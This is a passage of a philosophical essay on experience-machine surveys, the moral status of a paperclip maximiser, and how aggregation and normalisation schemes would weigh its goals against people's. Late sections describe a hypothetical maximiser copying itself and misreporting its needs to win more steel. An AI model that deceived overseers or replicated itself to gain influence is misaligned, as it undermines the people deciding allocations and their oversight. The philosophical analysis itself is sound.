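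This bias towards what people already have is common elsewhere. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar as a reward for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped, though swapping was free. If people feel the same way about whole lives, an optimiser that served only their present desires would tend to keep them in the life they already had, whether or not that life was inside a machine.

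But De Brigard had only about 24 students in each group and did not test Nozick's original scenario on any of them. His reversed scenarios also made the machine the status quo, so status quo bias could also have inflated the number who wanted to stay. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who leave the machine would lose their home and everyone they know, and that wanting to keep those things is rational.

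Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students about a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Of 82 students, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16 per cent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's scenario. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

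Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone could recommend the machine to Boris and still think reality is good for him. They might think so much extra pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this explanation too, since far more people left the machine for Monaco than for prison.

Rowland therefore repeated the Boris experiment with 81 people recruited online, but told them that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 of them, or 90 per cent, said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist would say. But Rowland had asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

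The encyclopedia's other objection is harder to answer. Boris loses nothing by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who suspects that reality *might* be good for him has a reason to recommend it. The result is evidence that few people are convinced hedonists, but it doesn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

Later surveys suggest that other people matter a great deal to the choice. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asked 140 Americans about a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42 per cent said that connecting would be best for them. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all connected to machines of their own and would be out of contact for good, and 68 per cent of this group favoured connecting. He concluded that people care less about reality than about their relationships, even if they continue those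 relationships only with simulations. But the second group could not have reached their family and friends in reality either, so they may have wanted real company and settled for a substitute.

The way the experiences are produced also affects whether people accept them. In Hindriks and Douven (2018), *Nozick's experience machine*, 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that would give them pleasurable experiences. The pill is less strange, but it also leaves people in the real world, with feelings that may not suit what is happening to them. The higher acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that people would accept an illusion in a more familiar form.

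Most of these studies asked about one person's life, whereas an optimiser that maximised felt satisfaction would have to consider everyone's. In 2021 Kimberly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The encyclopedia cautions that a question about everyone may prompt moral judgements instead of judgements about wellbeing. It also cautions that some participants may have imagined the pleasure as boring or disgusting, although boredom would contradict the description of the machine.

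## Whether a single-minded maximiser's goals count morally

Anyone who sets out to satisfy everyone has to decide who "everyone" includes. We have mostly discussed the paperclip maximiser's effects on people, but our actions could also affect it. Suppose engineers have locked a maximiser in a building where it can do no harm, and next door there is a ton of steel wire that nobody else wants. We could bend the wire into paperclips without giving anything up, and the machine would prefer that we did. Do we have any moral reason to do it?

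A hedonist would see a reason to make paperclips for a paperclip-maximising machine only if the machine would feel better as a result, and a convincing photograph of paperclips would then work just as well. A preference utilitarian who counts the machine's goal as a desire would have a reason to make real paperclips, even if the machine never found out about them. On an objective-list theory, the machine's life might go well if it had goods such as knowledge or achievement, but paperclips that we made for it would hardly count as its achievement.

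These answers leave a lot open, because philosophers disagree about what pleasure, desire and achievement are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing. On some accounts, pleasure is a particular feeling, or a quality that experiences share as sounds share loudness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that AI systems have anything like this. On other accounts, an experience is pleasant because the one who has it wants it, which would make pleasure easier for a machine to have. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks that pleasure represents a net increase in the fulfilment of one's desires. A maximiser that tracked its progress might come close to fitting this description.

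Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of achievement is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft using the language model GPT-4. Whenever it works out how to make a new item, it adds the instructions to a library of skills. Perfectionists think a good life consists in developing one's capacities, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that on this view systems like Voyager could eventually have significant wellbeing. A paperclip maximiser would presumably become a superb engineer, so it might have even more. An objective-list theorist could reply that only worthwhile achievements are good for anyone, which might rule out making paperclips and virtual diamond tools.

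### Thermostats and companies

Desire theorists need an account of which things have desires. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature, and whether we violate its preference if we open a window. He suspects that when people talk about preferences they mean those of agents, especially conscious ones. But he sees no sharp boundary, and he might give the thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight, so small that he would probably rather thwart the preferences of ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds.

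Tomasik's reason is that we can see people and animals as very complicated thermostats, which use sensors and act to stay in a steady state. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that thermostats share what matters about us, just as the carbon in both people and charcoal doesn't show that charcoal has a very small moral claim.

We also don't need desires to explain what a thermostat does, because a wiring diagram is enough. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, philosophers such as Daniel Dennett credit something with beliefs and desires only when doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact.

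Companies pass this test more easily, since we can often predict a supermarket's prices by supposing that it wants to make a profit. Tomasik notes that economists often use the same type of formula for a shopper's utility and a firm's output. Yet he doesn't care about companies apart from the people in them, and he finds it odd to count both. He isn't sure that his view would survive further reflection. He is more inclined to care about unconscious aliens, perhaps because he can more easily imagine being one. That may explain his sympathy for the aliens, but it doesn't show that they deserve it more than companies do.

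Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a more principled distinction, on which something has desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette fails this test. A puppeteer can make it behave as if it had almost any desires, but each movement happens because of what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. They argue that companies fail for a similar reason. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so partly because of her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. A paperclip maximiser would pass, because its designers gave it a goal but don't decide how it bends each piece of wire.

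In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) sees good reasons to accept that companies really have beliefs and desires. He thinks we feel no sympathy for companies because they have no emotions.

### A planner that feels nothing

The main example in *AI Wellbeing* is the language agent, a program that combines a large language model with files recording what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed several of these agents in Smallville, a simulated town. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans. Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If he was right, this agent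 wanted a party, and by the same reasoning a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the marionette test to exclude the characters of a novelist who works out what each of them would do, given their beliefs and desires. The test might also exclude language agents, because a language model does something similar for them. But the novelist is a different being from her characters, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the language model as part of the agent, like a person's cerebral cortex.

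A disposition to act may not be enough, as Quinn's example of the man with the radios suggests. In a more ordinary case, which Mogensen takes from Heathwood, you leave the last slice of pizza, although it looks delicious, because you don't want to be the person who takes it. You did what you were most motivated to do, but it seems natural to say that you gave something up. Mogensen calls this motivation a behavioural desire. He contrasts it with an attitudinal desire, which involves a positive emotion towards the thing you want, or at least a tendency to feel one. You had an attitudinal desire for the pizza, but probably not for good manners. He thinks only the fulfilment of attitudinal desires can make someone better off.

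This would exclude a maximiser that only calculates which action leads to the most paperclips, but it might include one that, in some sense, took pleasure in them.

Mogensen doesn't think this delight would have to be conscious. He cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Mogensen treats this as evidence that emotional reactions can occur unconsciously. Critics have suggested that the participants had conscious feelings that were too slight or too brief for them to notice.

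Mogensen also considers a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan about a planet of robots that make art and form families but have no conscious experience. You have captured a small one and are about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs you to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue, and concludes that an agent matters morally if it has preferences about itself that guide its behaviour. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks we are responding to the robots' emotions, since we don't react this way to breaking up a company. He puts limited weight on the example, because it is hard to imagine a desperate mother without imagining that she feels something.

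Other philosophers doubt that today's machines meet even the standard conditions. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that the leading versions of all three theories do not imply that current AI systems have wellbeing. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that machines that aren't conscious could be incapable of wellbeing if the desires that matter have to be connected to conscious experience. Mogensen notes that, on many theories, having an emotion involves registering changes in one's own body, such as a faster heartbeat, and chatbots have no bodies. But he worries that these theories may be based too narrowly on animals.

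### Whether wellbeing requires consciousness

Few philosophers think that something could matter morally without being conscious, as Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, observes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument against requiring consciousness for wellbeing goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the things that are good for us are not experiences. For example, a desire can be fulfilled without our noticing.
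2. Something without consciousness could have these goods.
3. Anything that can have such a good is capable of wellbeing.
4. So something without consciousness could have wellbeing.

To support the third step, they imagine a "zombie" that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose we give it a single, unchanging experience of a plain white visual field. It is hard to see how this could turn the zombie's fulfilled desires into benefits if they weren't benefits before. They think a constant mild pleasure would make no difference either.

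Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), grants the first two steps for the sake of argument but rejects the third. Health is plausibly good for beings with wellbeing, and a plant can be healthy, but it doesn't follow that a plant has wellbeing. He agrees that the white field would make no difference, because it feels neither good nor bad. He thinks the mild pleasure would give the zombie some wellbeing, but that it has no connection with what the zombie wants. If an AI wanted to help us, felt motivated to do so and felt satisfied when it succeeded, Veit thinks we would judge its success good for it.

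Sleep raises a further difficulty for the consciousness requirement, because someone's desires might be fulfilled while she is unconscious, and she could naturally say on waking that her life had improved overnight. Defenders of the requirement can answer that she only needs to be *capable* of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being could then have wellbeing without ever having an experience. Veit accepts this. He imagines that scientists print an exact copy of a human being, keep it frozen and destroy it five years later. He thinks the copy's life could have gone well or badly, though its actual wellbeing is zero.

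Veit also describes someone with an unconscious desire she can never become aware of. If she learned that she had been working towards something that didn't consciously attract her, she would hardly think that achieving it had made her life better. This is a good reason to doubt that unconscious desires matter in people. It is weaker evidence about the maximiser, because the woman's hidden desire seems alien by comparison with her conscious ones, and an unconscious machine has no conscious desires.

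### Aliens who want the digits of pi

Tomasik imagines conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. If we encountered them, a preference utilitarian would care to some degree about whether they succeeded. Tomasik grants that this may seem preposterous, but he says that if we were the aliens, we would really care about the digits, and some things humans value seem no less absurd to him. If it is good to fulfil desires whatever they are for, we can't dismiss the aliens' desire, or a conscious machine's desire for paperclips, because its object is silly.

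It may still matter whether the aliens have feelings. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have serious intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure or suffering. If the aliens were like this, a hedonist would give them no weight. Mogensen would say that they don't benefit from fulfilled desires if they have no emotions at all. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans for a tiny benefit to beings with feelings. Mogensen doesn't have to disagree, since he argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) that autonomy can give someone moral standing even without wellbeing. It is less clear how a consequentialist would use this idea, because respect for autonomous beings doesn't obviously provide an amount of good to add to a total.

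The table shows how the cases come out according to what an agent needs in order to count.

| What an agent needs | Thermostat | Company | Unfeeling planner | Pi-computing aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant experiences (hedonism) | No | No | No | Yes, if they enjoy or suffer |
| A goal that guides its behaviour (a simple desire theory) | Barely, if at all | Yes, unless it is like a marionette | Yes | Yes |
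| A goal with positive emotion behind it (Mogensen's version) | No | No | Only if it has unconscious emotions | Yes, if they have emotions |
| Goods such as knowledge (an objective-list theory) | No | Perhaps | Yes, unless only conscious beings can benefit | Yes |

### Wishes about the rest of the world

Even if the maximiser is conscious and wants paperclips with real feeling, paperclips may not be good for it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argued against the theory that fulfilling any of a person's desires is good for that person. In his example, he wants a stranger to recover, and the stranger does so without his knowing. He found it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better.

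Parfit considered the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He imagined being a parent in exile who can never hear from his children. If he simply wants their lives to go well and an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for him on this theory. But suppose he tried to give them a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes as a parent. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, so his own life has gone worse, even if he never finds out.

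The exile can't get round this restriction by wanting to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit thought a Success Theorist should deny that this desire is really about the exile's own life. He compared the case to cutting his own cheek while shaving, which makes it true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but doesn't change Confucius himself.

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, reached a similar restriction from a different starting point. Several philosophers had identified a person's interest with whatever she would most want to do if fully informed. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade because he wants his friends to live more than anything else. On this account he has done what is best for himself, so he hasn't sacrificed anything. Overvold proposed that a desire counts towards someone's interest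 only if its fulfilment logically requires that person to exist at the time. The soldier's friends can survive without him, so his desire for their survival doesn't count towards his interest, and his act can be a sacrifice.

Richard Brandt, whose earlier account Overvold had criticised, found this restriction counterintuitive. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he rejected desire theories altogether, partly because we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Overvold's condition also excludes desires about what happens after one's death. Parfit thought a Success Theorist should include some of these, since the exile's failure as a parent is no less a failure if it becomes apparent only after his death.

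The paperclip maximiser's only final goal fails both tests. A paperclip can exist without the machine, and the desire for more of them is not about the machine's own life. The machine also wants to keep running, but only as a means to more paperclips, and desire theorists often count only things wanted for their own sake. It would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips than carrying on. On the theory that Parfit rejected, melting itself down would then be in its interest. With his or Overvold's restriction, nothing is in its interest, so we can't benefit it by fulfilling its desire.

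A machine whose final goal was instead to be a successful maker of paperclips would not have this problem, because its goal would be about its own life, much like the exile's desire to be a good parent. But this machine would have no reason to want us to make the paperclips for it.

A preference utilitarian could instead hold that a wish can matter even if fulfilling it isn't good for the one who has it. Tomasik imagines that a dying man asks you, with nobody else present, to make sure his fortune goes to his favourite grandson. If you say nothing, some of the money will come to you, and you can give it to important charities without the man ever knowing. Tomasik is inclined to think that it would still be wrong to ignore the man's wish, though he isn't sure. He pictures such wishes as invisible strings that we break when we violate them. On this view, we have some reason to bend the wire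 if the machine's goal is a genuine desire.

Parfit's and Overvold's restrictions thus depend on the idea that what is good for someone must involve her own life. They don't follow from the claim that it is good for desires to be fulfilled.

### Proposals to leave some preferences out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted utilitarians to ignore what he called external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he discussed people who don't swim but want their town to build a pool because they admire athletes. Suppose ten people want a pool to swim in, fifteen want a theatre to go to, and eight admirers of athletes want the swimmers to have their pool. If each preference has equal weight, the pool wins by eighteen to fifteen. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers' preferences twice, once on their own behalf and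 again through their admirers. Hostile preferences are more troubling, since people whom racists despise would get less simply because racists want them to have less.

Dworkin thought utilitarians should accept this exclusion because part of the appeal of their theory is that it treats everyone as an equal. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that counting each of the eight admirers' own preferences once is not double counting. Leaving those preferences out would instead treat the admirers unequally.

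Hart's reply seems right if we are only trying to maximise the fulfilment of preferences, since the admirers' preferences are as real as anyone's. Dworkin's exclusion comes from an idea of fairness that we would have to add to that aim. The exclusion also fits the paperclip maximiser poorly, because the machine's preference isn't about what other people should get, and if nobody else wants paperclips, counting it doesn't count anyone else's preference twice. We could exclude every preference that isn't about one's own enjoyment, but we would then have to ignore a dying botanist's wish for a forest to survive.

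Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in 1977, covering antisocial preferences such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. Without some such exclusion, desire theorists have to accept unpleasant conclusions, as in Parfit's example of someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life of causing as much pain as he can undetected. On the Success Theory, that life would be best for him.

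Harsanyi's theorem doesn't itself exclude sadistic preferences. Suppose a sadist wants to watch a recording of someone who suffered long ago, and nobody else minds whether he does. If we apply the Pareto principle to everyone's actual preferences, it is better to show him the recording. Harsanyi can avoid this result only by removing the sadist's preference before applying the principle, which he justifies on the grounds that utilitarianism is based on goodwill. A utilitarian can reasonably believe that, but someone who thinks fulfilling preferences is good in itself need not accept it.

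The paperclip maximiser would dismantle a city for its steel without malice towards anyone. Harsanyi could try to exclude all preferences whose fulfilment would harm others, but this would also exclude many ordinary ones, such as wanting a job that someone else wants.

R. M. Hare let extreme preferences compete with everyone else's. He thought that when we say something ought to be done, we must accept its being done in every similar case, including those where we would suffer. Most people who favour persecuting others would change their minds if they took this seriously. Hare's fanatic would hold to his ideal even if he suffered for it, like a Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that he could not refute such a person by argument, though he thought true fanatics were rare.

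In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that a fanatic who fully understood what his victims would suffer would come to want, as strongly as they do, not to suffer it if he were in their place. The fanatic would keep his ideal only if his desire for it outweighed all of these desires together. Hare accepted that the fanatic's desire should then prevail, but he didn't expect anyone's desire to be that strong.

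Like the fanatic, the paperclip maximiser would accept its own destruction for its goal, since it would melt itself down for enough paperclips. But it may have no opinion about what ought to be done, in which case it has nothing to reconsider in response to Hare's argument. His expectation about the strength of human desires is also less reassuring when applied to a machine. Still, his response fits preference utilitarianism better than Dworkin's or Harsanyi's exclusions do, because he gives the fanatic's desire its full weight and relies on other people's desires to outweigh it. We would need to know how strong the maximiser's desire is to tell whether other people's desires would outweigh it too.

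## How much weight a single-minded maximiser would get

Hare expected other people's desires to outweigh a fanatic's. Even if we agree that a paperclip maximiser counts morally, whether their desires would also outweigh its desire depends heavily on which common scale we use to compare them.

### Nozick's utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice we make for it than we lose. He argued that utilitarians, who want the largest total utility, would have to accept that we should "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

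Parfit doubted that we can imagine a utility monster. In a reply quoted in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021), he says the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. The gap between its life and that of the luckiest person you know would be like the gap between that person's life and a barely conscious oyster's. Parfit thought that because we can't picture such a life even dimly, the example has less force than it seems to. Barta answers that a moral theory should also have acceptable implications for merely possible beings, and that people may one day be able to build a utility monster.

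Parfit's reply is less useful against a paperclip maximiser, because a million paperclips are easy to imagine. But we have no reason yet to think that a million paperclips would be a large gain for the machine. Nozick stipulated that his monster gains more than other people lose, whereas the description of the maximiser specifies only its goal.

### A hundred units of steel

Suppose ten people and one maximiser have to share 100 units of steel. Each person can use up to 5 units, perhaps for a bicycle and some pans, and scores 0.2 points for each unit used, for a maximum of 1 point. The maximiser makes 1,000 paperclips from each unit and scores one point per paperclip.

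If we add up these raw scores, a unit of steel is worth 1,000 points to the maximiser and at most 0.2 to anyone else, so the maximiser gets all the steel. But its points are arbitrary, since any positive multiple of a utility function represents the same preferences. If we scored the same machine by crates of ten million paperclips instead, a unit of steel would be worth only 0.0001 points to it, and the people would get everything they could use.

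An obvious remedy is to give every agent a score of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. The people's scores already run from 0 to 1. The maximiser does worst with no steel and best with 100 units, so each unit now adds 0.01 to its score. The total is highest, at 10.5, when the people get 50 units and the maximiser gets the other 50, which nobody else can use. If the maximiser gets everything, the total is 1.

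Barta classifies utility monsters by how much they gain from extra goods as they get more of them. A "universal" monster always gains more than anyone else, so it takes everything. He also describes four partial kinds:

- A sub-optimal monster starts to gain more than other people before they have all they want. Barta compares it to a king who lets his peasants eat but never lets them eat their fill.
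- A para-optimal monster always wants more but gains less and less from it, so other people end up with nearly all they want.
- An optimal monster eventually has enough, like a race of giants who get more out of each pound of food than small people do but can still eat their fill.
- A supra-optimal monster takes everything that is left once other people have all they want.

Barta thinks we can accept the optimal and para-optimal kinds. We already give more food to taller people, and more medical attention to dying people than to those with minor injuries. He rejects the other kinds largely because their utility would have to grow without limit, which he thinks is impossible for a finite mind.

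This classification only works if we already have a common scale. The maximiser is a universal monster if we use raw scores and a supra-optimal one if we scale every agent from 0 to 1. In Barta's mathematical definitions, a universal monster gains at a high constant rate and a sub-optimal one at a low constant rate, but we can't determine from the maximiser's preferences whether its rate is high or low.

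His argument about finite minds is also doubtful in this case. A utility function that rises without limit describes what the machine prefers, and the machine needn't contain or feel an infinite amount of anything. Putting a limit on the function wouldn't make the machine seek fewer paperclips either. If its score for n paperclips were n/(n + 1,000), the score could never reach 1, but each extra paperclip would still raise it, so the machine would still seek every piece of steel.

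### Copies that share a goal

Software is easy to copy. Suppose several identical maximisers each want there to be more paperclips, no matter which copy makes them. Turning a unit of steel into paperclips adds 0.01 to every copy's score. With 20 copies, this adds 0.2 to the total, the same as giving the unit to a person who can use it. With 21, it adds 0.21, so the total is highest if all the steel becomes paperclips.

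This happens only because the copies share a goal. If each copy cared only about the paperclips it made itself, a unit of steel could benefit just one of them, and the people would keep their 50 units however many copies there were. People's shared goals have the same advantage. When a town decides whether to build a bridge, for example, it makes sense to add up the benefits to everyone who would use it.

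A maximiser that knew we were going to divide the steel this way would have a reason to copy itself. Even if each copy used up a unit of steel, making 20 of them would leave 80 units for paperclips instead of 50.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses a similar problem in politics. If people could duplicate themselves, elections might depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One suggested solution is to require people who copy themselves to share their vote with the copies. If 21 maximisers likewise shared a single weight, a unit of steel for paperclips would again be worth 0.01, and the people would get their 50 units.

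This solution is harder to defend if the copies have feelings. Pain in 21 copies seems much worse than pain in one, but we would ignore the difference if the copies shared a single weight. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in another place.

We could also consider how long an agent has its preferences. Tomasik compares a being that wants the same thing for a billion years with one that exists for a millisecond, and thinks the extra time should count. He proposes counting "agent-moments", the moments when someone holds a preference. Suppose each of our ten people wants steel for 80 years, and we multiply each agent's score by the number of years it wants steel. A single maximiser would then get all the steel if it lasted more than 1,600 years, 20 times as long as each person.

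It might not need that many calendar years. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and that a longer life should be measured in time as the mind experiences it. At a thousand times human speed, 1,600 years of experience would take about 19 months. Tomasik admits that his proposal may be counterintuitive even for humans, since it could make helping old people more important than helping young ones.

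### Scales that give everyone an equal say

Scaling every agent from 0 to 1 seems fair because it makes the gap between best and worst the same size for everyone. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this gap the range and compare it with other properties we could make equal instead. They focus on how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

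Sen doubted that using the range was especially fair. He pointed out that we could just as well set the worst option at 0 and make the scores of all the options add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the gap between best and worst rather than, say, the gap between best and average.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour variance, the average squared distance of an agent's scores from their mean. They compare several precise versions of the idea that everyone should have an "equal say", and argue that the most natural assumptions lead to variance. Variance depends on all the options, while the range depends only on the two most extreme.

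We can compare these methods using five plans, which give the maximiser 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 units of steel and divide the rest equally among the ten people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximiser scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each person scores 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. With one maximiser, every method below gives the people their 50 units. The methods differ in how many copies of the maximiser it would take for all the steel to go to paperclips.

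| What we make equal for every agent | Maximiser's figure before rescaling | Each person's figure before rescaling | Copies needed to take all the steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus worst (equivalent to Sen's example) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15 |
| Variance | 0.125 | 0.16 | 18 |
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Best minus average (Sepielli's example) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 34 |

We can equalise the gap between best and average, for example, by dividing each agent's scores by that agent's gap. A unit of steel is then worth 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67, to a person who can use it, and 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, to each copy. The unit is worth 0.66 as paperclips if there are 33 copies and 0.68 if there are 34, so it takes 34 copies to outweigh the person. If there were 25 copies, this method would let the people keep their steel and the other three methods would not, even though all four equalise something.

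We also have to decide which outcomes each scale includes. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish "narrow" scales, which use only the options in the present choice, from "broad" ones, which cover all the choices an agent might face. On a narrow scale, our maximiser's best outcome is 100 units of steel. If it could get a million units in some other choice, then on a broad scale each unit is worth only a millionth of its range, and it would take more than 200,000 copies of the maximiser to outweigh the people. The people's scales don't change, because each person can still use only 5 units. So on a broad scale, an agent that is never satisfied has very little influence over any one choice.

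MacAskill and colleagues prefer broad scales partly because narrow ones can give circular advice. When there are only two options, a narrow scale assigns 1 to each agent's favourite and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as taking a vote. Suppose Ann ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and the maximiser ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan we choose, one of the others scores higher when we compare just those two.

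Agents can also exploit these scales by lying. Suppose the maximiser claims that it needs 54 units of steel, that less would be worthless to it, and that more would be no better. Giving it 54 units takes 4 units from the people and lowers their score by 0.8 of a point, but raises the maximiser's reported score from 0 to 1. So it gets 54 units instead of the 50 it would have got by being honest. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on these methods with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, says that no efficient way of setting the scales prevents this unless it lets one agent decide everything. It also says that the group's search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense", because no method clearly stood out.

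Tomasik's objection would remain even if everyone were honest. He imagines an agent whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. If each agent's outcomes are scaled from worst to best, the extra cookie counts as much as the difference, for someone else, between being tortured to death and having a fulfilling life. Equalising variance doesn't help, because two agents with only two possible outcomes each would still have gaps of the same size. Tomasik would instead give more weight to more intense feelings.

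Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about all "equal say" methods. Under these methods, a digital thermostat might get as much weight as a complex mind, and emotions would make no difference, although we normally consider them when judging how much someone wants something. If we equalise everyone's scores, we assume that no one has more at stake than anyone else, but whether anyone does is one of the things we wanted to find out.

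### Putting the worst off first

Instead of adding up scores, we could follow Rawls and make the position of the worst off as good as possible. Economists call this rule *maximin*. In *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain that Rawls measured people's positions by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, not by utility. But we can still apply the rule to our scores from 0 to 1.

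If each person gets x units of steel, each scores 0.2x and the maximiser scores (100 − 10x)/100. The lowest score is as high as possible when these two scores are equal. Each person then gets 3.33 units, the maximiser gets 66.7, and all of them score about 0.67.

A rule meant to protect the worst off gives the maximiser more steel than adding up the scores does, because the machine gains so little from each unit that it needs a lot to catch up. Making copies of itself wouldn't help, since all the copies would have the same score and only the lowest score counts.

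Under maximin, the maximiser gets even more steel on the broad scale, where its best outcome is a million units. To keep its score equal to the people's, we would have to give it 99.995 units and each person 0.0005. Stretching the scale took away most of its influence when we added up the scores, but under maximin it gives the maximiser nearly everything. The maximiser takes our steel because it gains so little from each unit, unlike Nozick's monster, which takes it because it gains so much.

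Harsanyi thought that giving absolute priority to the worst off would lead to extreme redistribution and might even cause a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often applied maximin to taxation without getting extreme results, because they account for how taxes affect incentives. A similar effect might protect our ten people if they had to produce the steel themselves and would produce less when they could keep only a little of it.

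### Whether preferences can supply the scale

All of these divisions start from the same preferences. The ten people want 5 units of steel each, and the maximiser wants as many paperclips as possible. Its objective function ranks the outcomes for the machine but doesn't determine how many paperclips are worth one bicycle.

In "Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?", a chapter in Fleurbaey and colleagues' volume, Broome argues that we can't get the answer from preferences of some other kind either. He is willing to let utilitarians use a person's choices among gambles to measure how strongly she prefers one thing to another. But he thinks this leaves them with no way to compare her preferences with someone else's.

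Hare treated the strength of a preference as something we experience. Broome points out that we have far too many preferences to experience them all. He would rather be paid £120,000 a year than £119,950, and £119,950 than £119,900, but he has no time to feel either preference.

Harsanyi relied on what he called extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives, including the characteristics of the people living them. For example, I might prefer being a philosopher with a philosopher's tastes to being an economist with an economist's tastes. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them to compare how well off different people are. Harsanyi thought everyone would have the same ones if the lives being compared included whatever causes people's preferences.

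Broome sees no reason why people would agree about which life they would prefer. He values philosophy more than economics and would rather not have an economist's values, while many economists may feel the opposite. If there is a true answer about which life is better, people might agree once they knew enough. But their preferences would then depend on what is good, and preference utilitarians hold the reverse.

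Harsanyi's own example has the same problem. He proposed to compare his benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a new sailing boat by asking himself how much he would benefit from the boat if he had his friend's hobby and skill. Broome objects that this treats the benefit to a keen sailor as a fact that Harsanyi can estimate before forming any preference.

The economist Ken Binmore suggested that extended preferences would eventually converge, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. On his theory, people would come to attribute stronger preferences to those with more bargaining power. Broome replies that this may explain what people will believe about one another, but doesn't justify those beliefs. He concludes that comparisons between people require a theory of what is good that isn't based on preferences.

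His argument is even stronger when we compare people with a paperclip maximiser. If you could be one of the ten people with 5 units of steel or the maximiser with 50, you would probably choose to be a person. The maximiser would choose whichever life led to more paperclips, and wouldn't care what it was like to live either. We have no reason to expect these preferences to converge, however much you both learned.

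A hedonist would be in a better position, at least in principle, because she could ask how much pleasure the steel would bring to each of them, though the answer might be very hard to find.

### Weighting by power

Tomasik also considers methods that depend on what agents can pay or negotiate for. Economists could measure how much each person would pay to get what she wants, but this gives the most weight to the rich. A billionaire might spend an extra $5 on his yacht without thinking about it, while someone out in the cold could not afford $5 for a coat. Tomasik thinks it would be unreasonable to conclude that the billionaire benefits more from the money.

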